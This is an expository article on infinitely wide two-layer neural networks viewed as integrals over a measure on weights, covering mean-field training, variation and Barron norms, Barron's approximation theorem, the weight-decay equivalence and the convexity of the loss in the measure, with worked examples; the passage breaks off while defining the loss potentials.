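# Infinitely wide neural networks as integrals over a measure on weights, and the mean-field view of training

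## How can a wide network be written as an integral over its weights?

An infinitely wide neural network is a mathematical idealisation of a network with very many neurons. A finite network's list of neurons, each with its own weights, becomes a distribution of neurons over the space of all possible weights, and the network's output becomes an integral over that distribution. The mean-field view of training, whose name comes from the physics of large systems of interacting particles, studies how learning changes the distribution. The theory is most complete for networks with a single hidden layer.

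### The two-layer network and its training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights (or parameters). A two-layer network takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it to $N$ hidden neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs, subtracts a threshold, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ (the activation function) and multiplies the result by an output weight. If neuron $i$ has hidden weights $w_i$, threshold $b_i$ and output weight $a_i$, the network's output is the average

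$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x - b_i).$$

The most widely used activation, as Peyré (2025) notes in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, is the ReLU, $\varphi(z)=\max(0,z)$. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum passes the threshold, and a straight line after that. The nonlinearity is essential, because an average of linear functions is only another linear function. The first of the two layers turns the input into $N$ neuron values and the second reduces those values to one number. (Terminology varies: Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the same object a one-layer network, since it has one hidden layer.)

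Training fits the weights to examples, each a pair of an input $x$ and a desired output $y$. A loss function measures the misfit, and the usual choice here is the squared error $(y-f(x))^2$ averaged over the examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves all the weights a small step downhill, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from one example, or a few, at each step. Write $\theta=(a,w,b)$ for the parameters of one neuron and $\sigma(x;\theta)=a\,\varphi(w\cdot x-b)$ for its contribution to the output. The stochastic step then takes the form that Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) use in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*:

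$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + 2s\,\bigl(y-f(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\,\sigma(x;\theta_i),$$

where $s$ is the step size, with the factor $1/N$ absorbed into it. The other $N-1$ neurons enter this update only through $f(x)$, the average over all of them. A particle that feels its neighbours only through their average is exactly the situation that physicists call mean-field.

The loss is generally not a convex function of the weights, so a downhill path may end in a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum. This difficulty motivates describing the network as an integral over a measure on its weights.

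### From a sum to an integral

A measure assigns an amount of mass to each region of a space, so that the masses of separate regions add up. A probability measure has non-negative mass with a total of 1. The Lebesgue integral of a function $g$ against a measure $\rho$, written $\int g(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)$, is the total of $g$ weighted by mass. To compute it, we group the points $\theta$ by the value of $g$. For example, we find the mass of the region where $g$ lies between 0.30 and 0.31 and multiply it by 0.30. We do the same for every other narrow band of values, add the results, and let the bands shrink.

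The integral of school calculus cuts the horizontal axis into short intervals, so it needs an axis and a notion of length along it. Lebesgue's version needs only the mass that $\rho$ assigns to each region. If the mass sits in a few isolated points, called atoms, the integral is an ordinary finite sum. If the mass is spread out with a density $p(\theta)$, the integral is the familiar $\int g(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$. The mass can also be divided between the two, with half on one point and half spread smoothly. The same notation covers all of these cases, and when $\rho$ is a probability measure, the integral is the average value of $g(\theta)$ for $\theta$ drawn at random from $\rho$.

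Now put mass $1/N$ on the parameters of each neuron of a finite network. With $\delta_\theta$ for a unit mass at the point $\theta$, this gives the empirical measure

$$\rho_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{\theta_i}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)=\int \sigma(x;\theta)\,\rho_N(d\theta).$$

So far nothing has changed. The second formula is the original sum in different notation, exact at every $N$, with no limit involved. The step to infinite width is to allow any probability measure $\rho$ in place of $\rho_N$:

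$$f(x;\rho)=\int \sigma(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

We can recover a finite network by drawing $N$ neurons independently from $\rho$ and averaging their outputs. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches $f(x;\rho)$ as $N$ grows.

Writing the network as an integral makes its output linear in $\rho$, even though each neuron depends on its own weights in a complicated way. For example, the measure $0.3\rho_1 + 0.7\rho_2$ gives 0.3 times the first network's output plus 0.7 times the second's. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore also convex in $\rho$. The factor $1/N$ doesn't change which functions a finite network can represent, since larger output weights can compensate for it, but it does affect how far each neuron moves during training.

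### Two worked examples

The absolute value needs two ReLU neurons, one for each side of zero:

$$|x| = \max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

To match the averaging convention, both neurons get output weight 2. In the coordinates $(a,w,b)$, the measure is then $\rho=\tfrac12\delta_{(2,1,0)}+\tfrac12\delta_{(2,-1,0)}$, which puts mass one half on each neuron's parameters. Integrating over $\rho$ gives the same function as the width-two network.

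The parabola $x^2/2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 is different. A finite ReLU network in one dimension is always a broken line, so no finite number of neurons reproduces a curve exactly. A continuum of them does:

$$\int_0^1 \max(0,x-b)\,db=\int_0^x (x-b)\,db=\frac{x^2}{2}\qquad (0\le x\le 1).$$

The first equality holds because a neuron with threshold $b$ above $x$ outputs zero. Here every neuron has $a=1$ and $w=1$, and $\rho$ spreads the thresholds evenly over $[0,1]$. The integral matches the parabola only for $x$ in that interval. It equals 0 for negative $x$ and $x-\tfrac12$ for $x$ above 1.

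A finite network can still follow the parabola closely. If $N$ neurons have thresholds $\tfrac{1}{2N},\tfrac{3}{2N},\dots,\tfrac{2N-1}{2N}$, their average is a broken line that touches the parabola at every multiple of $1/N$ and differs from it by at most $1/(8N^2)$ in between. With ten neurons, the largest error is 0.00125.

In such cases, the second derivative of $f$ gives a quick way to read off the measure. Each ReLU neuron with $w=\pm1$ bends the graph only at its threshold in $x$, so the second derivative gives the amount of bending the measure contributes at each point. For the parabola, the second derivative is 1 throughout the interval, which matches the even spread of thresholds. For $|x|$, all the bending happens at zero, where both atoms have their kink.

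### Signed measures and probability measures

Two versions of the integral appear in the literature. The first treats the output weight as mass. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, writes

$$f(x)=\int \varphi(w\cdot x-b)\,\mu(dw,db),$$

where $\mu$ is a signed measure, one that may have negative mass, on the hidden weights alone (in his notation a single symbol stands for $w$ and $b$ together). A sum of $k$ neurons with output weights $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_k$ corresponds to $k$ atoms with those masses. The total variation of $\mu$, its total absolute mass, is then $|\eta_1|+\dots+|\eta_k|$, provided the atoms sit at different points. The second version is the one above, a probability measure $\rho$ on the full triples $(a,w,b)$, in which the output weight is a coordinate and every neuron carries the same positive mass.

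Going from the second to the first is a matter of multiplying and forgetting. For any region $B$ of hidden weights,

$$\mu(B)=\int_{(w,b)\in B} a\;\rho(da,dw,db),$$

so each bit of mass gets multiplied by its output weight, and contributions at the same $(w,b)$ add up or cancel.

The reverse direction needs a choice. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, start from the Jordan decomposition $\mu=\mu_+-\mu_-$, which splits a signed measure into a positive and a negative part with no overlap. They divide $\mu_++\mu_-$ by the total variation $V$ to obtain a probability measure, draw hidden weights from it, and set the output weight to $+V$ where $\mu$ is positive and $-V$ where it is negative. Take the triangular bump

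$$\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,x-2),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The three masses are $1$, $-2$ and $1$, so $V=4$. A random draw lands on threshold 0 with probability one quarter, on threshold 1 with probability one half and on threshold 2 with probability one quarter, and the matching output weights are $4$, $-4$ and $4$.

An ordinary three-neuron network represents the same bump with probability one third on each threshold and output weights $3$, $-6$ and $3$. Both probability measures give the same $\mu$. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) call the passage from $\mu$ to $\rho$ a lifting. They show that every signed measure of finite mass has such a lift, and that the average of $|a|$ under any lift is at least the total variation of $\mu$. Equality holds when there is no cancellation, as in both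 lifts of the bump, where the average is 4.

The signed form has one unknown number per location and suits methods that decide how much weight each possible neuron should get. The lifted form is more natural for gradient descent, which changes output weights and hidden weights together, because, as Chizat and Bach put it, "weight becomes just another coordinate of a particle's position."

### Many measures, one function

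The empirical measure $\rho_N$ does not depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping neuron 3 with neuron 17 changes the parameter vector but leaves the measure and the output unchanged, so a network of $N$ distinct neurons corresponds to $N!$ parameter vectors but only one $\rho_N$. Mei and colleagues observe that the risk (the expected loss on new data) depends on the parameters only through their empirical distribution, so the measure is enough to determine it. The measure also does not determine the width. Duplicating every neuron in a network of width 100 gives a network of width 200 with the same averages and therefore the same measure.

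That removes some redundancy, but a good deal remains, because different measures can still give the same function. With ReLU neurons the simplest source is rescaling: doubling $w$ and $b$ while halving $a$ moves the neuron to another point in parameter space and leaves its output alone. Another comes from the identity $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, which lets pairs of neurons produce straight lines. Straight lines can cancel, as in

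$$x-2(x-1)+(x-2)=0.$$

Replacing each bracket with its pair of ReLU neurons gives a signed measure with six atoms and total variation 8 whose output is zero for every input. Adding any multiple of this measure to another network's measure doesn't change that network's output.

In *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2021) study such invisible measures. Since the map from measures to functions is linear, two measures represent the same function exactly when the map sends their difference to zero. The measures sent to zero form the map's infinite-dimensional null space. Sonoda and colleagues describe this entire null space within a suitable space of densities, for activations including the ReLU, and show that each target function has one representation of smallest norm in that space.

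Restrictions on the measure can remove the ambiguity. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh (2021), in *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks*, recall a 2019 theorem by Ongie and co-authors for ReLU networks on the whole of $d$-dimensional space. It requires hidden weight vectors of length 1, a separate linear function plus a constant, and an even measure, which puts equal mass on $(w,b)$ and $(-w,-b)$. Those two neurons have their kink in the same place and open in opposite directions, so they differ only by a linear function plus a constant. Under these conditions, any function that can be represented has exactly one representation. This does not contradict the infinite-dimensional null space, because the fixed length rules out rescaling and evenness rules out moving mass from one neuron of such a pair to the other.

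Training data, however, occupy a bounded region, where uniqueness fails again. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh prove that on a ball, several even measures yield the same function. The simplest example is a neuron whose kink lies outside the ball. Inside the ball, the neuron is linear (or zero), so the separate linear part can absorb it. If two measures represent the same function, so does every mixture of them, which gives a continuous path of networks with identical outputs. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh suggest that these paths may be related to mode connectivity, the observation that paths of low loss often join separately trained networks.

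### Where the idea came from

Integral formulas for networks predate the mean-field theory by decades. Bach traces his formulation to approximation theory, particularly Barron's 1993 work. Sonoda and colleagues trace theirs to Murata's 1996 ridgelet transform, which computes a density on hidden weights directly from the target function. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) later established several representation formulas for the ReLU case in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*.

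The optimisation side begins with *Convex Neural Networks* by Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (NIPS 2005, proceedings published in 2006). They imagined a network that contains every possible hidden neuron, so that only the output weights remain to be learned, and observed that the training problem is then convex. Their algorithm adds neurons one at a time. They also described ordinary training in these terms, where moving a neuron's hidden weights from $v$ to $v'$ means setting the output weight at $v$ to zero and giving its old value to the output weight at $v'$.

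Four groups then studied the training dynamics independently within about five weeks in 2018. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) dates the work of Mei and colleagues to 18 April, that of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos and that of Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden to 2 May, and that of Chizat and Bach to 24 May. Nitanda and Suzuki had already treated a finite set of neurons as a discretised measure in 2017, as Chizat and Bach acknowledge. The 2005 work had designed a new algorithm around the convex problem, but the 2018 papers kept gradient descent and studied how the measure evolves under it.

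## Which functions have such an integral form, and how many neurons approximate them?

By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, provided that its activation is not a polynomial. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out that the theorem is of limited use because it gives no rate at which the error falls as width grows, so the required width could be ten neurons or $10^{100}$. The integral form leads to a rate that depends on how much mass the measure needs to represent the function.

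### The variation norm

Many signed measures represent the same function, so Bach uses the cheapest of them. The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest total variation among all measures that represent it:

$$\gamma_1(f)=\inf\Bigl\{\,|\mu|(\mathcal V)\;:\; f(x)=\int_{\mathcal V}\varphi(w\cdot x-b)\,\mu(dw,db)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of allowed hidden weights and $|\mu|(\mathcal V)$ is the total variation of $\mu$. The space $\mathcal F_1$ contains every function for which this number is finite.

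With ReLU neurons, $\mathcal V$ must be bounded. Otherwise, we could repeatedly double $w$ and $b$ and halve the mass without changing the function, so every function would have norm zero. Bach therefore keeps the hidden weights on a sphere.

A finite network with output weights $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_k$ has norm at most $|\eta_1|+\dots+|\eta_k|$. The norm can be smaller, because a different measure may represent the same function with smaller total variation. For instance, the six-atom measure of the previous section has total variation 8 but represents the zero function, whose norm is 0. A large number of neurons doesn't imply a large norm, since a network of a million neurons with output weights of one millionth each has norm at most 1.

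### A smaller space with a squared penalty

Suppose we fix a probability measure $\tau$ that covers all of $\mathcal V$, and allow only measures with a density $p$ relative to it, so that $\mu(dv)=p(v)\,\tau(dv)$ with $v=(w,b)$. The total variation is then $\int|p|\,d\tau$. If we penalise the squared density instead, we get a second norm,

$$\gamma_2(f)^2=\inf\int p(v)^2\,\tau(dv),$$

with the infimum again over all densities that represent $f$. The functions with finite $\gamma_2$ form the space $\mathcal F_2$. It is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which means that a single function of two inputs, the kernel, determines the whole space. Here the kernel is $k(x,x')=\int\varphi_v(x)\,\varphi_v(x')\,\tau(dv)$, where $\varphi_v$ is the neuron with hidden weights $v$. Learning in $\mathcal F_2$ is computationally easy. One can work with the kernel directly, or draw hidden weights from $\tau$,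 freeze them and fit only the output weights. (A space of this type returns in the kernel limit of training.)

Every function in $\mathcal F_2$ also belongs to $\mathcal F_1$. Since $\tau$ has total mass 1, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\int|p|\,d\tau\;\le\;\Bigl(\int p^2\,d\tau\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

and so $\gamma_1(f)\le\gamma_2(f)$.

The converse fails even for a single neuron. We can approximate one neuron with a density by spreading a mass of 1 evenly over a small neighbourhood of its weights. If the neighbourhood has $\tau$-mass $\varepsilon$, the density there is $1/\varepsilon$. The total variation is 1 for every $\varepsilon$, but the squared penalty is $\varepsilon\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^2=1/\varepsilon$, which grows without bound as the neighbourhood shrinks.

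In one dimension, we can show that no other density does better. Take neurons $\max(0,x-b)$ with $\tau$ uniform over thresholds $b$ in $[0,1]$. As in the previous section, the density must equal $f''$, so it is unique, and the $\mathcal F_1$ and $\mathcal F_2$ norms are $\int|f''|$ and $(\int (f'')^2)^{1/2}$. A neuron with its kink at $x=\tfrac12$ has a second derivative concentrated at that point, which no density can represent, so the neuron is in $\mathcal F_1$ but not in $\mathcal F_2$.

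One exception is a neuron whose kink lies outside the region of the data, because it is linear on that region and linear functions belong to both spaces. Linear functions still have a smaller norm in $\mathcal F_1$. For ReLU neurons on the unit sphere, Bach bounds the $\gamma_1$ norm of a linear function of unit slope by 2 in every dimension, while its $\gamma_2$ norm grows like $\sqrt d$.

### The sampling argument

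Write $f(x)=\int\sigma(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)$ with a probability measure $\rho$, draw $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ independently from $\rho$, and let $f_N$ be the average of the $N$ neurons. At any fixed $x$, each term $\sigma(x;\theta_i)$ is a random number with mean $f(x)$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\bigl(f_N(x)-f(x)\bigr)^2=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(\sigma(x;\theta_i)-f(x)\bigr)\bigl(\sigma(x;\theta_j)-f(x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

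Independence makes every term with $i\ne j$ vanish. The $N$ terms with $i=j$ each equal the variance of one neuron's output, so

$$\mathbb E\bigl(f_N(x)-f(x)\bigr)^2=\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\sim\rho}\bigl[\sigma(x;\theta)\bigr].$$

We can bound the error using the variation norm by taking the signed measure with the smallest total variation that represents $f$ and lifting it to a probability measure with output weights $\pm\gamma_1(f)$, as in the previous section. If no hidden neuron exceeds $B$ in absolute value on the data, the variance of each sampled neuron's contribution is at most $B^2\gamma_1(f)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives an expected mean squared error of at most $B^2\gamma_1(f)^2/N$ for $N$ sampled neurons. At least one draw has an error no larger than the expected error, so some network with $N$ neurons achieves this bound.

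The typical error therefore falls like $1/\sqrt N$, and halving it takes four times as many neurons. The input dimension $d$ doesn't appear in the rate. E and colleagues compare this with Monte Carlo integration, which for the same reason avoids the exponentially many points that a grid needs in high dimension.

For example, the parabola $x^2/2$ on $[0,1]$ is the average of the neurons $\max(0,x-b)$ over thresholds $b$ distributed uniformly on $[0,1]$. At $x=1$ a random neuron outputs $1-b$, which has mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $\tfrac1{12}$. The average of $N=100$ independent random neurons therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/1200}\approx 0.029$, compared with a true value of 0.5. At a general $x$ the variance of one neuron's output is $x^3/3-x^4/4$, which averages to $\tfrac1{30}$ over the interval, so the root-mean-square error with 100 neurons is about 0.018.

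Evenly spaced thresholds do far better here, with a largest error of $1/(8N^2)$, or 0.0000125 for the same 100 neurons. Random sampling is a poor way to build a one-dimensional network, but it is useful in high dimension, where an even grid of hidden weights would need exponentially many points.

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, credits the argument to Bernard Maurey. It is still the usual proof. *Barron Space Representations for Elliptic PDEs with Homogeneous Boundary Conditions* (2025) refines it for cosine neurons to bound the error in the function and its first derivatives together, again at rate $1/\sqrt N$.

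### Barron's theorem

The sampling argument needs a function that already has an integral form. Barron supplied a condition that guarantees one. His neurons are sigmoidal, meaning that the activation is bounded and rises from 0 far to the left to 1 far to the right. The condition concerns the Fourier transform $\hat f(\omega)$, which gives the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector $\omega$ when we write $f$ as a superposition of waves. Define

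$$C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

If $C_f$ is finite, then for every $N$, some network of $N$ sigmoidal neurons plus a constant approximates $f$ on a ball of radius $r$ with mean squared error at most $(2rC_f)^2/N$. This holds for any probability distribution of inputs on the ball.

The proof turns waves into neurons:

1. The Fourier formula expresses $f(x)-f(0)$ as an average of shifted and rescaled cosines, with frequencies drawn from the probability distribution proportional to $|\omega||\hat f(\omega)|$.
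2. Each cosine varies in only one direction, so a staircase of step functions of $\omega\cdot x$ approximates it. The heights of the steps add up to at most $2rC_f$.
3. A very steep sigmoid is nearly a step.
4. So $f-f(0)$ is a limit of averages of sigmoidal neurons with output weights of size at most $2rC_f$, and the sampling argument finishes the proof.

Barron also proved a limit on methods that fix their basis functions in advance and fit only the coefficients, as polynomial and Fourier expansions do. For any choice of $N$ fixed functions, some target in his class has a squared error of at least order $N^{-2/d}$. The idea is that there are exponentially many mutually orthogonal cosines of about the same frequency, and $N$ fixed functions can't approximate all of them well. In 20 dimensions, halving $N^{-2/d}$ takes $2^{10}=1024$ times as many functions, whereas halving $1/N$ takes twice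 as many neurons. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) proves similarly that no linear method efficiently approximates the variation spaces of ReLU networks.

The rate in the theorem does not depend on the dimension, but the constant $C_f$ can. For the Gaussian $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt d$, which is harmless. For most functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, Barron expects $C_f$ to be exponentially large in $d$. $C_f$ is finite if the function is smooth enough, but the smoothness required grows with dimension. Bach's comparable condition for ReLU networks requires all derivatives up to order $(d+3)/2$ to be bounded, which means up to order 52 for 101 inputs.

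For ReLU networks, the best possible rate is $N^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, according to the survey *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025). When $d=1$ this is $N^{-2}$, the rate of the evenly spaced thresholds above. When $d=100$ the exponent is $-0.515$, so in high dimension sampling, with its rate of $N^{-1/2}$, is close to optimal. The constants behind the improved rates are often intractable, according to the same survey.

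### Barron space

Barron's Fourier condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The version for ReLU networks requires $\int|\omega|^2|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$ to be finite, which forces $f$ to have continuous second derivatives. A single ReLU neuron has a kink, so it fails this condition even though a network with one neuron represents it exactly.

E and colleagues define the class from the networks themselves. For ReLU neurons, with the threshold counted as one of the hidden weights, the Barron norm is

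$$\|f\|_{\mathcal B}=\inf_\rho\int|a|\,\|w\|_1\,\rho(da,dw),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of absolute hidden weights and the infimum runs over all probability measures that represent $f$. Barron space contains the functions for which this is finite. The definition is close to that of the variation norm. It charges for the size of the hidden weights, where Bach fixes that size in advance.

Two theorems justify calling Barron space the natural space for two-layer networks. First, $N$ neurons can approximate any $f$ in the space with root-mean-square error of order $\|f\|_{\mathcal B}/\sqrt N$. Second, if a sequence of ever wider networks converges pointwise to a continuous function while the average of $|a|\,\|w\|_1$ stays below a constant $C$, then the limit is in the space and has norm at most $C$. Functions outside the space can still be approximated, but only by networks whose weights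 grow without bound.

The length $|x|$ of a vector is in the space, since up to a constant factor it is the average of $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ over Gaussian $w$. E and colleagues rule out the distance to a curved surface with a structure theorem, which shows that the kinks of a Barron function lie on at most countably many flat sets (points, lines, planes and so on). A function with a kink along a whole sphere is therefore not in the space. Every Barron function is also Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded.

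Everything above concerns networks with one hidden layer. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a generalisation to deep networks, with a norm for each layer that measures the expected error from replacing that layer's infinite-width limit with finitely many neurons.

### Why weight decay penalises total variation

Practitioners often train networks with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. For ReLU networks, this is equivalent to penalizing the variation norm, even though nobody computes that norm during training.

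Consider one neuron $a\max(0,w\cdot x-b)$ with cost $\tfrac12(a^2+|w|^2)$ and no charge for the threshold. Replacing $(a,w,b)$ by $(a/c,\,cw,\,cb)$ for any $c>0$ leaves the function alone but changes the cost to

$$\frac12\Bigl(\frac{a^2}{c^2}+c^2|w|^2\Bigr)\;\ge\;|a|\,|w|,$$

because $u^2+v^2\ge 2uv$. Equality holds when $c^2=|a|/|w|$, which makes the two layers' weights equal in size. For example, a neuron with $a=8$ and $w=2$ costs 34. Rescaled to $a=4$ and $w=4$, it computes the same function at a cost of 16, which is $8\times2$.

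After this rescaling, the network's total penalty is $\sum_i|a_i||w_i|$. We can then rescale again, dividing each hidden weight vector by its length and multiplying its output weight by the same number. This sum then equals the sum of the absolute output weights, which is the total variation of $\mu$ when the neurons are distinct. In the averaged convention, the same inequality shows that the mean of $\tfrac12(a^2+|w|^2)$ over $\rho$ is at least the mean of $|a||w|$.

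Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, attribute this equivalence to Neyshabur and co-authors (2014). They point out that a squared penalty on the weights acts on the function as an $\ell_1$ penalty, which favours few active neurons, although a squared penalty might be expected to spread the weight over many. It doesn't lead to $\mathcal F_2$ because training also adjusts the hidden weights. If those were frozen, a squared penalty on the output weights would lead to $\mathcal F_2$. The equivalence concerns global minima and doesn't show that gradient descent finds one.

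### The cost of a function in one dimension

With a single input, Savarese and colleagues compute the cheapest cost exactly. If the output may include a free constant, it is

$$\overline R(f)=\max\Bigl(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\bigl|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)\bigr|\Bigr),$$

where $f'(\pm\infty)$ are the slopes at the far ends. At a kink, $|f''|$ contributes the size of the jump in slope.

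To see why, let $\mu_+(b)$ be the mass on neurons $\max(0,x-b)$ and $\mu_-(b)$ the mass on neurons $\max(0,b-x)$. Both kinds bend the graph at $b$, so $f''=\mu_++\mu_-$, and the total variation can't be less than $\int|f''|$. Far to the right only the first kind is active, and far to the left only the second, so the two end slopes add up to $\int(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, and the total variation can't be less than the absolute value of this sum either. Given $f$, we can choose only how to divide the mass at each threshold between the two directions, and Savarese and colleagues show that the best division attains the larger of the two bounds.

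The infinitely wide network for the parabola has $f''=1$ on $[0,1]$, $f''=0$ elsewhere, and end slopes 0 and 1. Both terms equal 1, as does the total variation of its measure, so no representation has a smaller total variation. For the triangular bump of the previous section, the slope changes by 1, 2 and 1 in absolute value, so the minimum is 4, which again equals the total variation of its measure. The second term matters for functions like $f(x)=x$ on the whole line, which doesn't bend but needs two neurons and a total variation of 2.

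On a bounded interval, the first term is already visible in Taylor's formula, as Bach (2026), in *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, points out:

$$f(x)=f(-1)+(x+1)f'(-1)+\int_{-1}^{1}\max(0,x-b)\,f''(b)\,db .$$

Apart from the linear part, this is an infinitely wide ReLU network with $f''$ as its signed density.

So weight decay in one dimension amounts to a penalty on total bending. Joining the data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the end points, gives an exact fit with the smallest possible penalty, but usually not the only one. For example, a slope that rises from 1 to 2 incurs the same penalty whether it rises abruptly or gradually. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and with 100 neurons on the same ten points, using slight weight decay. Both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35, but with visibly different functions. *A Function Space View of Bounded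 Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) studies the same penalty for functions of several inputs, where kinks lie along lines or planes and the second derivative in a single direction is no longer enough.

### How much data the norm requires

A learner sees only $n$ examples, so approximation error is only part of its total error. In his 1993 paper, Barron measures complexity by the number of neurons. More neurons reduce the approximation error but increase the error from fitting limited data. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, he balances the two errors by using about $C_f\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$ neurons, which gives a mean squared error of order $C_f\sqrt{(d/n)\log n}$.

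Bach bounds the norm and leaves the width unlimited. If the learner picks the best fit among functions with $\gamma_1(f)\le\delta$, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most of order $\delta/\sqrt n$, however many neurons the network has. An infinitely wide network therefore needn't overfit if its total variation is bounded. For ReLU networks, Bach derives the following bounds, up to constants, on the excess risk, which is the expected loss beyond that of the best predictor of the given form.

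| Form of the target function | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz function of $d$ inputs | $n^{-1/(d+3)}\log n$ |
| Linear function plus a constant | $d^{1/2}\,n^{-1/2}$ |
| Network with $k$ ReLU neurons | $k\,d^{1/2}\,n^{-1/2}$ |
| Sum of $k$ functions, each of one linear combination of the inputs | $k\,d^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\log n$ |
| Function of $s$ linear combinations of the inputs | $d^{1/2}\,n^{-1/(s+3)}\log n$ |

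The first row comes from a trade-off between two errors. A function of norm $\delta$ can approximate a Lipschitz target to within about $\delta^{-2/(d+1)}$, ignoring logarithms, and the error from limited data is $\delta/\sqrt n$. The two errors are equal when $\delta=n^{(d+1)/(2(d+3))}$. Each is then $n^{-1/(d+3)}$, which decreases very slowly with $n$ when $d$ is large.

In the last row, the target depends on the inputs only through their projection onto an $s$-dimensional subspace. The measure can then put all its mass on neurons whose weight vectors lie in that subspace, and concentrating the mass this way doesn't increase the total variation. The approximation problem becomes $s$-dimensional, so $s$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. Learning requires no knowledge of the subspace, or even of whether one exists, because the problem to solve is the same in every row apart from a suitable choice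 of $\delta$. Bach calls this adaptivity. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound with $d=100$ and $s=1$ takes about 16 times as much data, compared with $2^{103}$ times without the structure.

$\mathcal F_2$ lacks this property for the same reason that it excludes single neurons: a density relative to $\tau$ with finite norm can't concentrate on a thin set of directions. Bach constructs functions of a single linear combination that have about $d/2$ bounded derivatives and still lie outside $\mathcal F_2$. Except for linear targets, his bounds for $\mathcal F_2$ have the same rate as the first row.

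These are upper bounds, and Bach doesn't prove matching lower bounds. The factor $d^{1/2}$ also remains, and Bach cautions in his 2026 notes that adaptivity removes the dimension from the rate but not necessarily from the constants. More seriously, the bounds apply to a learner that finds the best function of norm at most $\delta$, and Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that provably does so while keeping the improved rates. Barron likewise cautioned in 1993 that his theorem overcomes the curse of dimensionality in accuracy but not in computation.

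## Is training convex once the network is a measure, and what does that say about the loss landscape?

Finding the best measure is a convex problem for every two-layer network with a convex loss. The loss is convex along paths that take weighted averages of two measures. Gradient descent instead changes the measure by moving neurons, and it can stop far from the minimum because the loss need not be convex along the paths they follow.

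A toy problem shows both facts. The two training inputs, $x=+1$ and $x=-1$, both have target 1. Each neuron has a single weight $w$ and outputs $\max(0,wx)$, so it is active only on the input $+1$ if $w$ is positive and only on $-1$ if $w$ is negative. The loss is half the sum of the two squared errors.

### Convexity along mixtures

A network that sums the outputs of two such neurons fits both examples exactly with weights $(1,-1)$, and also with $(-1,1)$. The midpoint of these weights is $(0,0)$, where the network outputs zero everywhere and the loss is 1. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex in the weights. But the two solutions contain the same neurons in a different order, so they are the same measure, and this obstacle to convexity disappears when the loss is a function of the measure.

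Convexity follows from the linearity of the output in the measure. If we mix two probability measures $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ in proportions $1-t$ and $t$, the outputs mix in the same proportions. If the loss is convex in the output, then on each example its value at the mixture is at most $(1-t)$ times its value at $\rho_0$ plus $t$ times its value at $\rho_1$, and summing over examples gives the same inequality for the total loss. This property, called linear convexity or flat convexity, holds for every activation function and every dataset. Weight decay preserves it, because the average squared weight over the neurons is also linear in the measure. Any mixture of two optimal measures is therefore optimal too, as Wojtowytsch (2020) points out in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*.

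### The potentials V, U and Ψ

For the squared loss we can write everything out. Expanding the square in $L(\rho)=\tfrac12\sum_j\bigl(y_j-f(x_j;\rho)\bigr)^2$ gives

$$L(\rho)=\tfrac12\sum_j y_j^2+\int V(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)+\tfrac12\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta)\,\rho(d\theta'),$$

$$V(\theta)=-\sum_j y_j\,\sigma(x_j;\theta),\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\sum_j\sigma(x_j;\theta)\,\sigma(x_j;\theta').$$

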